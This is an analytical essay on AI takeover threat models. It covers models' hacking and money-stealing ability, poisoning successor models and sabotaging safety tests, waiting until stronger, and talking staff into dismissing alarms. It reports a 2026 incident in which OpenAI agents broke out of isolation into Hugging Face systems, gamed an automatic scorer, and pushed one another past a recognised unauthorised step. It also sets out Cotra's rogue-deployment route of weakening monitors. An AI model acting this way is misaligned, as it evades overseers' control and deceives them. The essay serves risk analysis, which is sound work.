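The evidence that models can break into computer networks has become much stronger since April. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, had built a simulated 32-step attack on a small company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that OpenAI's two newest models had, in every completed run, broken into a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost roughly $50 in compute, according to Thesis9's *Can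 GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

OpenAI's own assessment supports this. OpenAI (2026) classes GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability. *Path to Astra* defines a model at that level as one that can, without human help, either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets from a general goal.

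These tests are weak evidence about detection, though. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. In the April test, setting off alarms carried no penalty. Alarms would matter a great deal to a system trying to keep its access, and so would rare failures. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, but that result is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 22%.

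### Money

A model could use money to buy chips and hire people, and models have some ability to steal it. One of the benchmarks that Epoch AI collected contains 405 smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. Mythos Preview exploited all of them in simulation. That is a strong result, but the contracts were known to be vulnerable, because attackers had already exploited every one between 2020 and 2025.

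Keeping the money is harder. Victims notice theft, and authorities can freeze accounts and trace transfers. Honest work attracts no suspicion, but the pay goes to whoever owns the account, normally the developer or a customer. A system would need its own account, and to open one it would need a willing person or a fake identity.

Money is also slow to turn into influence. At a hypothetical $2 an hour each, renting 1,000 chips costs $17.5 million a year, and a leading AI company already runs its models on far more chips than that. A copy that had escaped onto rented computers would need money early, but a model still running inside the company would gain little from it. Alexander expects investors to offer a company with superintelligence all the money it wants, so the system wouldn't need to raise money itself.

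### Steering the successor

A model that works on AI research can influence the next model directly, through the code, data and tests it helps produce. Chan and colleagues warn that a misaligned system could "poison" the development of its successors, for example by making them share its aims or hiding their faults.

This option's main advantage is that a system wouldn't have to break in anywhere, because AI already completes about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development with only high-level supervision. A single bad change can also pass for an honest bug. But the risk of detection grows if the plan takes many changes. If reviewers have a 5% chance of catching each change, a plan with 20 changes has only a 36% chance of going unnoticed.

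It's doubtful that a system could pass on a particular aim to another model. It would have to know which training produces that aim, and human developers can't yet work that out reliably. Sabotage is easier, since weakening a safety test takes less skill than designing another model's goals.

Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), at the AI Security Institute, developed a way to look for such sabotage. They placed four models, including GPT-5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, in simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company to see whether the models would undermine safety research. They also studied whether the models could tell a test from real use, since finding no sabotage is most reassuring when they can't.

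### Staying quiet

A system that expects to become stronger may do best to wait. Suppose its chance of success is 5% if it acts now and 60% if it acts in a year. If $s$ is the chance that it still has its aims and its access by then, waiting is better when

$$s \times 0.60 > 0.05,$$

or when $s$ is above about 8%. During an intelligence explosion the gain from waiting would be large. But developers would also replace models faster, which lowers $s$ unless the successors share the system's aims. Staying quiet therefore works best in combination with steering the successor.

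Waiting passes three of the four tests easily. The system needs no special access, leaves almost nothing to detect and can still choose a different move later. But it needs a goal that lasts for months, and no one has shown that present models have one. It is also nearly impossible to tell from behaviour alone whether a system is waiting, because it would act the same way as a well-behaved one.

### What the Hugging Face incident shows

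In July 2026, OpenAI agents in an internal security evaluation got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Nobody told them to, and they didn't first persuade anyone to help. The incident shows that hacking can come before persuasion, and that an ordinary test can give agents enough motive to hack.

The Hugging Face incident doesn't show that the agents preferred hacking to the alternatives. The evaluation tested hacking, and OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for it, so the agents were already working on break-ins, and they had no human to talk to. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names cheating on the assigned tasks as a main cause. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the agents' behaviour for METR and Redwood Research, also writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that the agents were trying to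 fool an automatic scorer and weren't trying very hard to be sneaky or play a long game. A system planning for lasting influence might have chosen differently.

The incident is more informative about detection. An internal team at OpenAI noticed some of the unauthorised activity in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue. OpenAI began stopping the agents only on 19 July. People can evidently see a sign of hacking weeks before they understand it. The incident still ended badly for the model mainly responsible, because OpenAI quarantined its weights.

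Persuasion did play a part, but it happened among the agents. OpenAI found that they influenced one another's reasoning and didn't consistently distrust goals that other agents passed on. In one exchange, an agent paused because it recognised that a step was unauthorised, and another agent set it a deadline and told it to go ahead. If companies run thousands of agents, a power-seeking system may try to persuade other agents before it tries to persuade people.

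### How the moves combine

Few plans would rely on a single move, because each can supply what another lacks. Hacking can get a system into an account it has no permission to use. Money can pay for help that persuasion fails to win. Persuasion can keep a break-in from being investigated after someone notices it. If a break-in had a 30% chance of setting off an alarm, and a plausible explanation had a 50% chance of getting staff to dismiss the alarm, the explanation would cut the risk of a proper investigation from 30% to 15%. Reassuring a busy engineer about one alert takes far less skill than changing a determined opponent's mind.

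Cotra describes a route that combines nearly all of these moves inside one AI company. Agents first set up a "rogue deployment", copies that keep running on the company's computers outside its control. They weaken the monitoring that might find them, then recruit newer, more capable models. Meanwhile, the company hands over more of its work until the agents control its operations and the development of future models. By then, governments and armed forces may depend on those models too. Cotra wrote in late August that leading agents would probably be able to set up a rogue deployment within six months. This forecast covers only ability, and the later steps also require agents that want much more than to pass the tasks they are scored on.

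A system on this route might not need to persuade anyone outside the company. The company already buys the chips and electricity and trains the successors, and its customers pay for all of it. Alexander thinks that in a very fast takeoff, safety would depend on a few insiders (the company's leaders, alignment team and other employees). Even they might need little persuading if they already rely on AI to write the code and summarise the test results. Falsely reporting that a safety test went well would be deception, but it wouldn't require unusual charm. Alexander thinks superhuman persuasion would speed things up, but says the *AI 2027* story wouldn't change much without it.

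Outsiders would matter again when the plan needed new power stations, a change in the law or large numbers of robots. They would matter sooner if inspectors or a rival company's models could examine what was happening inside.
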